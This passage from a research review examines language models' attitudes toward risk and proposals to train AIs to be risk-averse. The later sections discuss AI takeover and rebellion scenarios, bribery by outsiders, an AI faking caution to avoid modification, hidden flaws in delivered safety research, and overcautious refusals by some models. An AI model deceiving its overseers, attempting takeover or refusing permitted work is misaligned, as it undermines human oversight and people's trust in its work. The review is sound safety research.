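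In another version of the prompt, more tokens would bring the recipient more GPU cores (processors for running AI), stronger adjustment of its later responses toward helpfulness, or, if the recipient was a person, $10 per token. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable shift, 18 of them toward the sure amount. Claude Opus 5 lowered its certainty equivalent by 0.5 tokens when its own GPU cores were at stake and by 1.1 when its own later behavior was. GPT-5.6 didn't change. The models had no evidence that anyone would deliver these consequences. A shift could also mean that a model values the tenth extra core less than the first, and Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to separate this from a dislike of risk.

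The size of the stakes affected even the models whose choices did not depend on the recipient. The gambles used to test this paid either half or one and a half times their expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million.

| Model | Risk premium at $10 | Risk premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
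| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

Claude Sonnet 5 valued an even chance of $5 million or $15 million at about $7.6 million. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at every gamble size. The prompt included the gamble's expected value, so the frontier models' caution didn't come from failing to calculate it.

The models' caution grew slowly with the stakes, a pattern that none of the simple utility functions produces. A CARA chooser with a 5% premium at $10 would have a premium of about 48% at $1,000, close to the maximum of 50%. Someone with logarithmic utility and no other wealth would have a premium of about 13% at every size. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may reproduce a human tendency to become more cautious as stakes rise, or that alignment training, which the previous section linked to caution, makes them more careful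 when more depends on the answer. Neither idea explains by itself why Llama 4 Maverick, which also learned from human text and went through post-training, showed no such trend.

### Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Claude Opus 5 is the main exception among the frontier models. It was cautious more often than the others, and its answers depended more on how the researchers asked. The standard deviation of its certainty equivalent between repetitions was 0.312 tokens, compared with at most 0.034 for GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Swapping the order of the options moved its certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens, and showing all eleven sure amounts together instead of one at a time moved it by 1.46. One sentence of the paper describes Opus 5 as the more stable model, but the figures and the rest of the discussion show the reverse.

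In realistic stories, Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of thirteen cases. The largest effect came from a story in which the model chooses between two frameworks for how many of every 100 decisions it may make without human review. One permits a fixed number, and the other permits either 80 or 10 with equal probability, an average of 45. Opus 5 chose the fixed number even when it was only 14, and wrote, "I don't value independent decision-making for its own sake." GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash compared the averages and chose the framework with the higher one.

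This answer is weak evidence of risk aversion. A certainty equivalent measures risk attitude only if the chooser wants more of the quantity. Opus 5 argued that more autonomy might be worse, and a risk-neutral chooser who believed that would also turn down the gamble. A story about a teachers' pension fund is a better example, since everyone involved prefers higher returns. Opus 5 often chose a sure 5.5% a year over an even chance of 12% or 2%, and argued that a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also cautious in this story.

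Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. It refused every question about tokens for itself, 70% of those in stories about AI systems and 33% of those in stories about people. Its refusals depended heavily on wording. In the autonomy story, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. A refusal isn't a choice of the sure amount, although Mikaelson and colleagues describe the refusals in their introduction as more extreme risk aversion. The refusals came with a safety filter code but no reason, so they may be weak evidence of how the model values gambles.

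### Expected value as a procedure

Mikaelson and colleagues propose that newer models treat each question as a calculation in which they multiply, add, and pick the larger number, and that they have no particular preference for risk neutrality. Someone who values every token equally would give the same answers on the token task. The two explanations lead to different predictions when the calculation is difficult, when it produces a tie, or when the prompt offers a different rule.

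Some of the evidence supports the idea that newer models moved toward expected value because they calculate it. Early GPT models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together and when they wrote out their reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier. Models also drifted away from expected value when they saw only past payoffs, which fits the same explanation.

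In some stories with thresholds, a bad result triggers a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Models were cautious in these stories, and rewording the prompt moved their switching point by only 1% to 6% of the range, compared with 15% to 24% in three stories where a low number had no stated consequence. Mikaelson and colleagues infer that answers are stable whenever a story makes one rule clear, even if that rule isn't expected value. The caution is compatible with risk neutrality, as with the threshold rewards described earlier.

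The researchers also used two language models to classify the reasons given in 13,538 replies where a model chose the option with the lower expected value. Most of the older models had calculated the expected value in at least 93% of these replies, and rarely got it wrong, but then gave the story more weight. Newer models more often ignored the story. Among replies where GPT models chose the option with the higher expected value, the share that never discussed the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

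Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that models did not become more consistent by learning to calculate. That conclusion is weakest for the GPT family, where the share of replies that stated an expected value rose from 54% to 94%, so more frequent calculation could explain part of the trend. The researchers also acknowledge that a written reason may not be the real cause of a choice.

There are other possible explanations for the shift. Larger models may be less sensitive to wording, whatever rule they follow. Training on mathematics may also teach a model to treat a gamble with stated odds as an exercise with one correct answer. The model would then be risk-neutral on anything that looks like an exercise, but this would not determine its behavior elsewhere. The pension story fits this idea, because the textbook answer there conflicts with advice about prudent investing. In some replies to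 the story, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated wealth after ten years of compounding, or another quantity suited to investments, instead of the average return.

A pure expected-value rule would give a premium of zero at $10 million, so the growing caution at high stakes is evidence that the rule doesn't fully explain the models' choices. Choices between options of equal expected value are also informative, because the rule favors neither option. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models gambled when the gamble was better than, worse than or equal to the sure option.

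| Model | Gamble better | Gamble worse | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 54% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% | 26% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% | 28% |

The newer models followed expected value closely and leaned toward the sure option when expected values were equal. Tak and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3-4B, which strongly preferred a bet with known even odds to an equally valuable one with unknown odds.

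Tak and colleagues also found that a prompt can replace the rule. When they told Qwen3-4B that it felt fear, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble was clearly better. When told that it felt anger, it sometimes took gambles that were worse than the sure amount. Its reasoning stayed calm, and it treated the emotion as an instruction about how to choose. Together, these results point to a strong default procedure more than a fixed attitude toward risk, with a mild preference for safety when the procedure gives no answer or the stakes are very large.

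When a task states no odds, a model can't use them to calculate expected value. Sun and colleagues found that when models judged the danger themselves, their order of boldness was mostly consistent across tasks. This suggests some stable difference between models that doesn't come from the calculation. But the order of the models by how strongly they responded to danger changed from task to task.

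### From stated gambles to conduct

Mikaelson and colleagues say that answers about lotteries may not predict how a model acts as an agent. Agents have to estimate the odds, decide how much to risk and deal with earlier results, and a model could handle each of these differently from a single stated gamble.

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) studied the link between self-reports and behavior inside four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models personality and risk questionnaires, and measured their behavior in two games, turning over cards and pumping up a balloon, where each further step can win more or lose what the player has. Then they added fixed patterns to the models' internal activations, a technique called *steering*, and observed which measure changed.

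Patterns built from descriptions of risk-loving people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed how the models played in none of 40. Patterns built from a model's own choices in a game changed its play in all 16 tests but had little effect on the questionnaires, and they retained only 7% of their effect in the other game. These models therefore seem to have no single internal setting for risk-taking that governs both games, let alone what they report about themselves. The evidence comes from small models under artificial intervention, and larger reasoning models might have a more unified setting.

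Letting models choose their bet size can greatly change their behavior. In the slot-machine game of *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), six models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games when every bet was $10, and in 5% to 72% when they could bet $5 to $100. With variable bets, the share of their balance they bet rose by 58% after a loss and by 28% after a win. With fixed bets, it rose by 10% after a loss, simply because the balance had shrunk. If each spin is independent, the last result doesn't affect the expected value of the next bet, so a model that followed expected value would have no reason to chase its losses.

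In a longer test, *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had frontier models bet through a simulated season of English Premier League football. The models received historical data and real bookmakers' odds, wrote their own prediction programs, and had to place at least one bet on each of 120 matchdays. They were told to maximize the long-run growth of their bankroll and were scored on the change in its logarithm. Every model lost money on average over five runs. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%, and several models were ruined in some runs.

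Overconfidence could explain these losses without any taste for risk. Bets of a penny were allowed, so a model that doubted its predictions could have kept nearly all its money. A bettor that follows the Kelly criterion exactly on even-money bets, and believes it has a 55% chance of winning, stakes 10% of its bankroll each time. If it actually wins 47.5% of the time, it will typically have lost about 70% of its bankroll after 120 bets. Grady and colleagues found that the models allowed too little for errors in their own estimates. A test that states the odds would not detect this kind of overconfidence.

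In live trading, the software around the model may matter more than the model. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers six months of two systems in which language models managed capital. A slider setting fixed how much the agents borrowed, even though the volatility of what they traded varied by a factor of 5.7. One setting of another slider accounted for 62% of forced liquidations. The frontier models made decisions of indistinguishable quality. A model's own certainty equivalent could have had little influence on position sizes that a slider controlled.

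Mikaelson and colleagues did not test the strongest public models of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and it is an open question whether the trend toward expected value continues in them. A more direct test of the trend's practical importance would first measure a model's certainty equivalents for stated gambles. The same model would then estimate the odds and choose its own stakes in a long task. Researchers would record its probability estimates along with its bets, so that they could distinguish a bold attitude toward risk from a mistaken forecast.

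## Training language models to a chosen attitude toward risk

Most of the risk attitudes described so far are side effects of training for something else. A developer can also choose an attitude and train a language model to have it. The right choice depends on whether the AI agent is risking its user's money or its own money and computing time.

### The user's attitude

When an agent handles a user's money, the obvious attitude toward risk to train it for is the user's own. That attitude can depend on the user's wealth, so no single default suits everyone. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, by Rethink Priorities, treats matching the agent's attitude to the user's as part of alignment.

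To match a user's attitude toward risk, a model has to work out which risks that person would accept. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues described different people to language models and scored how well the models' answers fit the caution expected of each person. The models did reasonably well in simple cases and worse in complex ones.

Wang and colleagues found that further training set a model's attitude toward risk better than prompts or examples did. Prompts moved models in the right direction but not by a precise amount, and examples in the prompt gave unstable results. A company that doesn't want to train a separate model for each user could train a single model that takes the risk level as an input, as Liu, Wu and colleagues did. They also describe Prompt Risk Control, which leaves the model unchanged and selects among prompts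 using a statistical upper limit on the loss from each. Both methods define risk by a score, so someone would still have to connect that score to the user's actual losses.

### The case for cautious AIs

A different argument applies to resources that the AI itself controls. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research nonprofit Forethought, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose making AIs risk-averse about these resources as a fallback, in case training leaves them with goals that nobody intended.

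Suppose an AI ends up wanting to make as many paperclips as possible. If it reveals this goal, its developers will retrain it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by trying to seize control. Thornley and MacAskill suggest that developers pay AIs for their work and let them spend the money as they like, subject to safety checks. An AI that rebelled and failed would then lose its pay.

How much an AI must be offered to cooperate depends on its attitude to risk. A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of seizing everything would cooperate only if guaranteed more than half of everything. If it estimated only a 51% chance that the company would keep its promise, the offer would have to exceed 0.5/0.51, or about 98% of everything.

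Now give the AI constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with a = 0.01 per dollar. Writing its utility as 1 − exp(−ax), we get 0 for no money and a value close to 1 for any enormous sum. An even chance of everything is therefore worth about 0.5. A 51% chance of x dollars is worth more than that when

0.51 · [1 − exp(−0.01x)] > 0.5,

which gives x > 100 · ln(0.51/0.01), or about $393. Thornley and MacAskill put it at $394. In general, if p is the AI's estimate of the chance of payment and q its estimate of the chance of a successful takeover, the offer has to exceed (1/a) · ln(p/(p − q)).

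| Chance of successful takeover | Chance of payment | Smallest offer to a risk-neutral AI | Smallest offer to a CARA AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% of everything | $69 |
| 50% | 90% | 56% of everything | $81 |
| 50% | 51% | 98% of everything | $393 |
| 90% | 95% | 95% of everything | $294 |
| 90% | 51% | none is enough | none is enough |

These are one-time sums. If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying far more than the minimum, partly because the company may misjudge how cautious or trusting the AI is, and partly because AIs may deserve fair treatment.

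The aversion can also be too strong. An AI might have to choose between cooperating for a 51% chance of $394 and trying to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It cooperates if a = 0.01 but steals if a is above about 0.07. At the other extreme, an AI with a = 0.000001 would value our coin flip at within a cent of $50 and choose it over the $40. Buying its cooperation would cost about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be affordable if its work were valuable enough.

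### Why constant absolute risk aversion

CARA suits this plan partly because its utility has an upper limit. Under logarithmic utility, which has no upper limit, a chance of a large enough prize can always outweigh a fixed offer. An AI with $1,000 and logarithmic utility would need about $316 million for certain to give up an even chance of $100 trillion, and more if the prize were bigger.

CARA also keeps an AI from becoming more willing to take risks as it grows richer. It makes choices easy to grade, because a trainer can tell which of two gambles a CARA AI should choose without knowing how much the AI already owns, what it expects to earn, or whether it counts other copies' money as its own.

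Thornley and MacAskill consider paying AIs in points that only the company can issue, which would cost almost nothing. They reject this because an AI could be risk-averse about points and still risk-neutral about something else it values, such as paperclips. Money and computing power, by contrast, are useful for nearly any goal. If an AI values every paperclip equally, knows that each dollar buys one, and chooses rationally, then it must be risk-neutral about dollars. Training it to be risk-averse about dollars must therefore change its values, beliefs or rationality. Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that its values would change, since mistaken beliefs or irrational choices would hurt its performance on other tasks. A trained network could also learn a separate habit for payment offers without changing its plans for paperclips.

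### Payments that follow reward

The simplest way to train on real money is to offer an AI small gambles and reinforce the choices a CARA agent would make. Thornley and MacAskill give the example of $4 for sure or an even chance of $10. But a CARA agent with a = 0.01 values that gamble at $4.88, so it would take the gamble, as a risk-neutral agent would. The prizes must be larger for the two attitudes to produce different choices.

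Their more ambitious method, *Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, adds payments to ordinary training. Let A_t be the AI's wealth after step t, with later payments discounted. A payment P_t adds η^(t−1) · P_t to this wealth, where η is the AI's discount factor for money. The reward r_t adds γ^(t−1) · r_t to the return G. The payments should raise the AI's utility in proportion to the reward:

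u(A_t) − u(A_{t−1}) = β · γ^(t−1) · r_t,

where β is a positive constant. When we add this up over all T steps, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving

u(A_T) = u(A_0) + β · G.

Expected utility therefore rises exactly in step with expected return. For CARA, the condition at each step becomes

exp(−a·A_{t−1}) · [1 − exp(−a·η^(t−1)·P_t)] = β · γ^(t−1) · r_t,

and solving for the payment gives

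P_t = −ln[1 − β · γ^(t−1) · r_t · exp(a·A_{t−1})] / (a·η^(t−1)).

The designer must limit rewards and wealth and keep β small enough that the quantity inside the logarithm stays positive. A negative reward produces a fine.

For example, if a = 0.01 and β = 0.009, with no discounting and no starting wealth, a score of 50 points pays $60 and a score of 100 pays $230. The second 50 points earn much more than the first because each further dollar adds less utility. Suppose the AI can either score 55 points for certain or take an even chance of 100 or 0. Ordinary training favors the 55, since the gamble averages 50. In dollars, this means choosing a sure $68 over a gamble that averages $115.

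The reward is unchanged, so training favors the same behavior as it would without payments. A policy that ignored the money and pursued points would earn the same return as a policy with CARA utility for money. The method discourages maximizing expected dollars, but it doesn't by itself give a policy a preference for dollars. Thornley and MacAskill derive the rule but don't report a training run that used it.

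The method also needs more than two possible returns, because right-or-wrong rewards can't distinguish between attitudes to risk. Thornley and MacAskill suggest using tasks with graded scores or length penalties, or letting the AI bet on its own success.

### Learning from small gambles

Shifting a model's stated choices takes little training. Thornley and MacAskill cite an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) in which one training pass over 32 examples made GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. The model also described itself as risk-averse, although the examples contained only choices. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) found the original GPT-4o risk-neutral between gambles, but it chose cautiously in other tests, so the size of the shift depends on the test.

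A fallback against takeover has to work at stakes far higher than a company could safely offer in training. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, used hypothetical gambles to test whether risk aversion generalizes to such stakes. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on prizes of up to $100, then tested it on prizes so large that the prompt had to explain them as quantities of resources. Each test question had a "Cooperate" option, which a CARA agent with a = 0.01 would choose, and a "Rebel" option with a higher expected payoff.

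Before training, the model chose "Cooperate" on about 2% of questions with astronomical stakes. Fine-tuning on worked answers raised this to about 70%, and so did a version that included questions with tied options. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and steering the model's internal activations raised it to 39%. The researchers found similar effects in four other models. They consider the results encouraging but not reliable enough for a safeguard, because even the best version chose "Rebel" about 30% of the time.

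The test doesn't require a model to have learned the CARA curve. In one question, the model has $70,000 and chooses between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. With either option, it otherwise loses the whole $70,000. Under CARA, that loss is so bad that only its probability matters, so a model could answer correctly by choosing the option less likely to lose everything. When all the prizes are gains of many thousands of dollars, choosing the more probable gain works equally well. Such a rule might be enough to prevent takeover, but it would also lead a model to steal a certain $10 instead of working for a probable $394.

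### Training a written character

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, 2026) tried describing the desired attitude instead of showing examples of it. They wrote a *constitution*, a list of first-person statements about the model's character. In it, they described the model as risk-averse about its own resources, gave the CARA formula with a = 0.01, and added that the model should still accept clearly good bets.

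The training used 960 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one, and no menus of numerical gambles. The model answered each dilemma without the constitution in its prompt. A copy of the model, with the constitution in its prompt, then calculated the probability it would have given each word of the answer. Training moved the first model's probabilities toward the copy's. The researchers repeated this with 12 versions of the constitution on four models and tested the trained models on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

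The table gives the share of CARA choices, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes. The third column uses the best of the 12 constitutions for each model, and the last uses the best of three methods of training on low-stakes questions from the benchmark.

| Model | No risk training | Constitution trained in | Constitution in prompt | Trained on benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
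| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 85% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 86% | 43% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 88% | 89% |

All four models could follow the constitution when it was in the prompt, but training instilled it much better in the Gemma models than in the others. The Gemma models changed little over about the first two million tokens of training and then improved sharply, so a shorter experiment might have missed the effect. Statements about identity ("I am risk-averse") worked better than instructions for particular situations. In one comparison, Gemma-4-31B made CARA choices 83% of the time with identity statements and 56% with situational instructions. Adding worked gambles to the constitution usually didn't help.

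Reruns of Zhang and colleagues' methods gave widely varying results. At astronomical stakes, fine-tuning on worked answers produced only 12% CARA choices in Qwen3.8-27B and 34% in Gemma-4-31B. Including tied options raised the figure to 87% for Gemma-4-31B but made no difference for Qwen3.8-27B. The 70% that Zhang and colleagues reached with one small model therefore does not reliably predict the effect of the same training on another.

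Dhoot and colleagues also tested whether the models had become too cautious. They offered the models 64 favorable gambles that a CARA agent would accept at a = 0.01 but refuse at a = 0.1. Before training, all four models had accepted every gamble. They also measured how often the models preferred an immediate reward to a larger later one. As a comparison, they trained each model on an unrelated character who looks after a small town's mineral collection.

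| Model | Favorable gambles accepted after training | Immediate reward before training | After risk-averse training (average) | After unrelated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 55% | 68% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 98% | 33% | 72% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 59% | 25% | 43% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0% | 7% | 26% | 6% |

Gemma-4-31B had the best benchmark score but refused every favorable gamble. When it could divide a budget between a safe option and a gamble, it put nothing into the gamble, usually answering in two tokens. With the constitution in its prompt, the same model accepted all the favorable gambles, so the constitution's wording alone doesn't explain the over-caution. The training seems to have taught it to refuse without calculating.

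Qwen3.8-27B did poorly on the benchmark but well at dividing the budget, where it wrote long calculations and chose the correct share in 86% of cases. The benchmark's instructions were to think briefly and return only a label, which may have hidden what the Qwen models had learned. A developer who relied on the benchmark alone would have chosen the model that refuses everything.

The growing preference for immediate reward matters because some of the proposed deals rely on delayed payment. In Qwen3.8-27B, training on the unrelated character produced about half of the increase, so part of it came from the training method. In the Gemma models, nearly all of the increase appeared only with the risk-averse constitutions. Scores on general knowledge tests and the models' answers about seeking power hardly changed.

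The constitution also included an instruction to follow a user's preferences with the user's money. After training, Gemma-4-31B made the CARA choice in 81% of questions about its own computing time but only 26% of questions about a user's money. The lower rate is roughly consistent with that instruction, although it is treated as weak generalization in the benchmark. Training on benchmark questions with ties raised the rate for users' money to 81%, which suggests that the model had begun to apply its own caution to other people's money.

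### From small stakes to large ones

If a single utility function governed all of an AI's choices, even modest caution about small gambles would imply absurd caution about large ones. The economist Matthew Rabin proved this consequence of expected utility in 2000, and *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) summarizes the result.

The choice between $40 and the coin flip illustrates this. Suppose someone has diminishing marginal utility and would take the $40 at every level of wealth. Compared with taking the $40, flipping gives an even chance of gaining $60 more or losing $40. If they refuse to flip, the additional $60 must add no more utility than the first $40, so the value of an extra dollar must fall by at least a third over that $100 range. The same holds for every other $100 range.

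Let m be the value of an extra dollar at some level of wealth. The next $100 adds at most 100m, the following $100 at most two thirds of that, and so on, so all gains from that point add at most 300m in total. Going down from the same point, losing the first $100 removes at least 100m, the second at least 150m, and the next $23 at least 51m. A loss of $223 therefore outweighs any possible gain, so this person would take a sure $223 over an even chance of any prize, however large.

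This conclusion is absurd for people, which suggests that a single utility function for wealth doesn't explain their caution about small bets. Thornley and MacAskill want this result for their plan, but the proof requires the same function to apply at every level of wealth, and a neural network need not have such a function. It could handle small bets, investments and opportunities to escape with different learned habits, because ordinary training doesn't require those habits to be consistent with each other.

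The models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested don't follow a CARA function, because their caution grew far more slowly with the stakes than CARA requires, if it grew at all. The researchers point out that users often try a model with a small sum before trusting it with a larger one. If a model's caution grows with the stakes, an investor who wants risk-neutral trading could approve it on a small account and then find it too cautious with the whole portfolio.

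Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that training on small gambles may not carry over to a real opportunity for takeover. They propose training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000, and they note that every alignment method has to rely on generalization to real takeover opportunities. They also argue that an AI needs only a general tendency to prefer a likely, modest payment to a less likely takeover. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of such a tendency at astronomical stakes, but only in answers to hypothetical questions. Thornley also co-wrote both experimental papers, so outside replications would be valuable.

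A general tendency toward risk aversion may not be enough to ensure cooperation if choices are noisy. To a CARA agent, a 51% chance of ample pay for cooperating and a 50% chance of gaining everything by rebelling differ by only 0.01 in expected utility. Under the earlier formula for noisy choices, with k = 10, the agent cooperates only about 52% of the time. If it is 90% sure of payment, it cooperates 98% of the time. *Risk Aversion Reversals* describes a related effect in some models of noisy choice, where the more risk-averse of two people chooses the safer gamble less often. Even if each of 1,000 copies cooperates with probability 99.9%, there is a 63% chance that at least one rebels, assuming their choices are independent.

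### Faked caution

An AI that understands its training and already has long-term goals could give cautious answers just to avoid being modified. It would look the same as a truly cautious AI until it had a good opportunity to rebel. Thornley and MacAskill accept that their method would fail against an AI that was both deceptive in this way and strongly attracted to vast resources.

They reply that such an AI is less likely to arise if developers train risk aversion early. Learning to follow instructions well may require the same understanding of the world that makes deception possible, whereas risk aversion is a simple pattern that a model might learn before it has that understanding. Training also doesn't have to produce exactly the right goal, because an AI with the wrong goal can still be safe to make deals with if it pursues that goal cautiously.

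The 32-example experiment only weakly supports the claim about timing. GPT-4o had already learned about risk, training and AI from huge amounts of text, so the experiment shows how quickly a finished model can change its answers, but not that a developer could instill the attitude before a model understands its situation. The breadth of the target is a better argument because it doesn't depend on the order of learning.

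### Usefulness

Ouyang and colleagues warn that alignment training can suppress valuable risk-taking. Thornley and MacAskill reply that an AI that is cautious with its own money can still be bold with someone else's. Hedge funds pay traders in ways that encourage them to take worthwhile risks with the fund's money, even though most traders are cautious with their own.

A small commission would have this effect on a CARA agent. Suppose the AI receives 1% of what it earns for a user, and the user wants to maximize expected dollars. When the AI chooses between $40 and the coin flip for the user, it receives either 40 cents for sure or an even chance of $1. With a = 0.01, the gamble is worth 49.9 cents to the AI, so it chooses the coin flip. A CARA agent is nearly risk-neutral at such small stakes.

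Diminishing marginal utility need not make a well-paid AI lazy, because a utility function for gambles doesn't determine how hard an agent will work for another dollar. In the wage model from the beginning of this report, a CARA worker's effort depends on the worker's share of output and the cost of effort, not on savings.

Work that nobody can evaluate is harder to buy, because a misaligned AI could deliver safety research that looks sound but contains a hidden flaw and still be paid. Thornley and MacAskill suggest audits, criticism by other AIs, and payment years later, when people can judge the work. With a five-year delay, the $393 payment would have to rise to $633 if the AI discounted at 10% a year, or to about $2,990 if it discounted at 50%. That is still cheap, but the AI would also have to believe that the company will exist and remember the promise.

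CARA can also make an AI too averse to small chances of large losses. With a = 0.01, an AI would reject a near-certain unlimited gain to avoid a 1-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000. If it valued human welfare in the same way, it might disobey a useful instruction that slightly raised the risk of a disaster. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining CARA with a goal of maximizing welfare. They prefer AIs that follow instructions within set limits, for which the worst outcome would be a serious act of disobedience.

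### Reasoning out of the attitude

An AI with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) can prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. That preference looks foolish, so a capable AI might reconsider it. Thornley and MacAskill reply that CARA is unusual but consistent. It satisfies the axioms of expected utility, so nobody can exploit a CARA agent with a series of trades that guarantees it a loss.

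Repeating a gamble doesn't change a CARA agent's preference either. Someone with moderate wealth and logarithmic utility might refuse one gamble but accept 100 together, because the results average out. Under CARA, the certainty equivalent of several independent gambles is the sum of their individual certainty equivalents. With a = 0.01, 100 coin flips are worth 100 × $38, or about $3,800, so the agent still prefers 100 payments of $40, although the flips would almost certainly earn more. The same reasoning applies to many copies of an AI that each face one gamble.

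This argument removes one reason for a model to abandon CARA, but a trained model will only approximate CARA. If caution is just one of the model's tendencies, further reflection could strengthen a different one, such as the tendency to calculate expected value, which newer models already show.

### AIs that expect to win

A CARA agent won't cooperate for any payment if it considers takeover at least as likely as payment. An AI that was certain of receiving $800 would have 99.97% of its maximum utility, so it would rebel only if it put its chance of success above 99.97%. A sufficiently powerful AI might be that confident. Thornley and MacAskill reply that weaker AIs will come first, including earlier versions of the same AI during training. Developers could pay those AIs to reveal their goals, find security flaws and help align their successors.

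The plan makes trust more important than money, including when outsiders try to bribe the AI. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that its developer will pay it a promised $394. An outsider whose promises it trusts only 50% can't win it over with any sum, but one who hands over $70 on the spot can. If the AI instead trusts the developer's promise 99%, the outsider needs an immediate payment of about $353. A developer therefore needs a long record of kept promises, which the legal trusts and public commitments proposed by Thornley and MacAskill are meant to build.

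A reader of Forethought's newsletter also worried that reckless AIs might attempt takeovers early and fail, which would warn people of the danger, whereas cautious ones would wait until they were almost sure to succeed. MacAskill replied that an AI paid to reveal its misalignment could provide a similar warning without the damage of a failed takeover. A paid confession alone would be weak evidence of misalignment, since an AI with harmless goals could also confess for the money. How the AI spent the money could be more informative.
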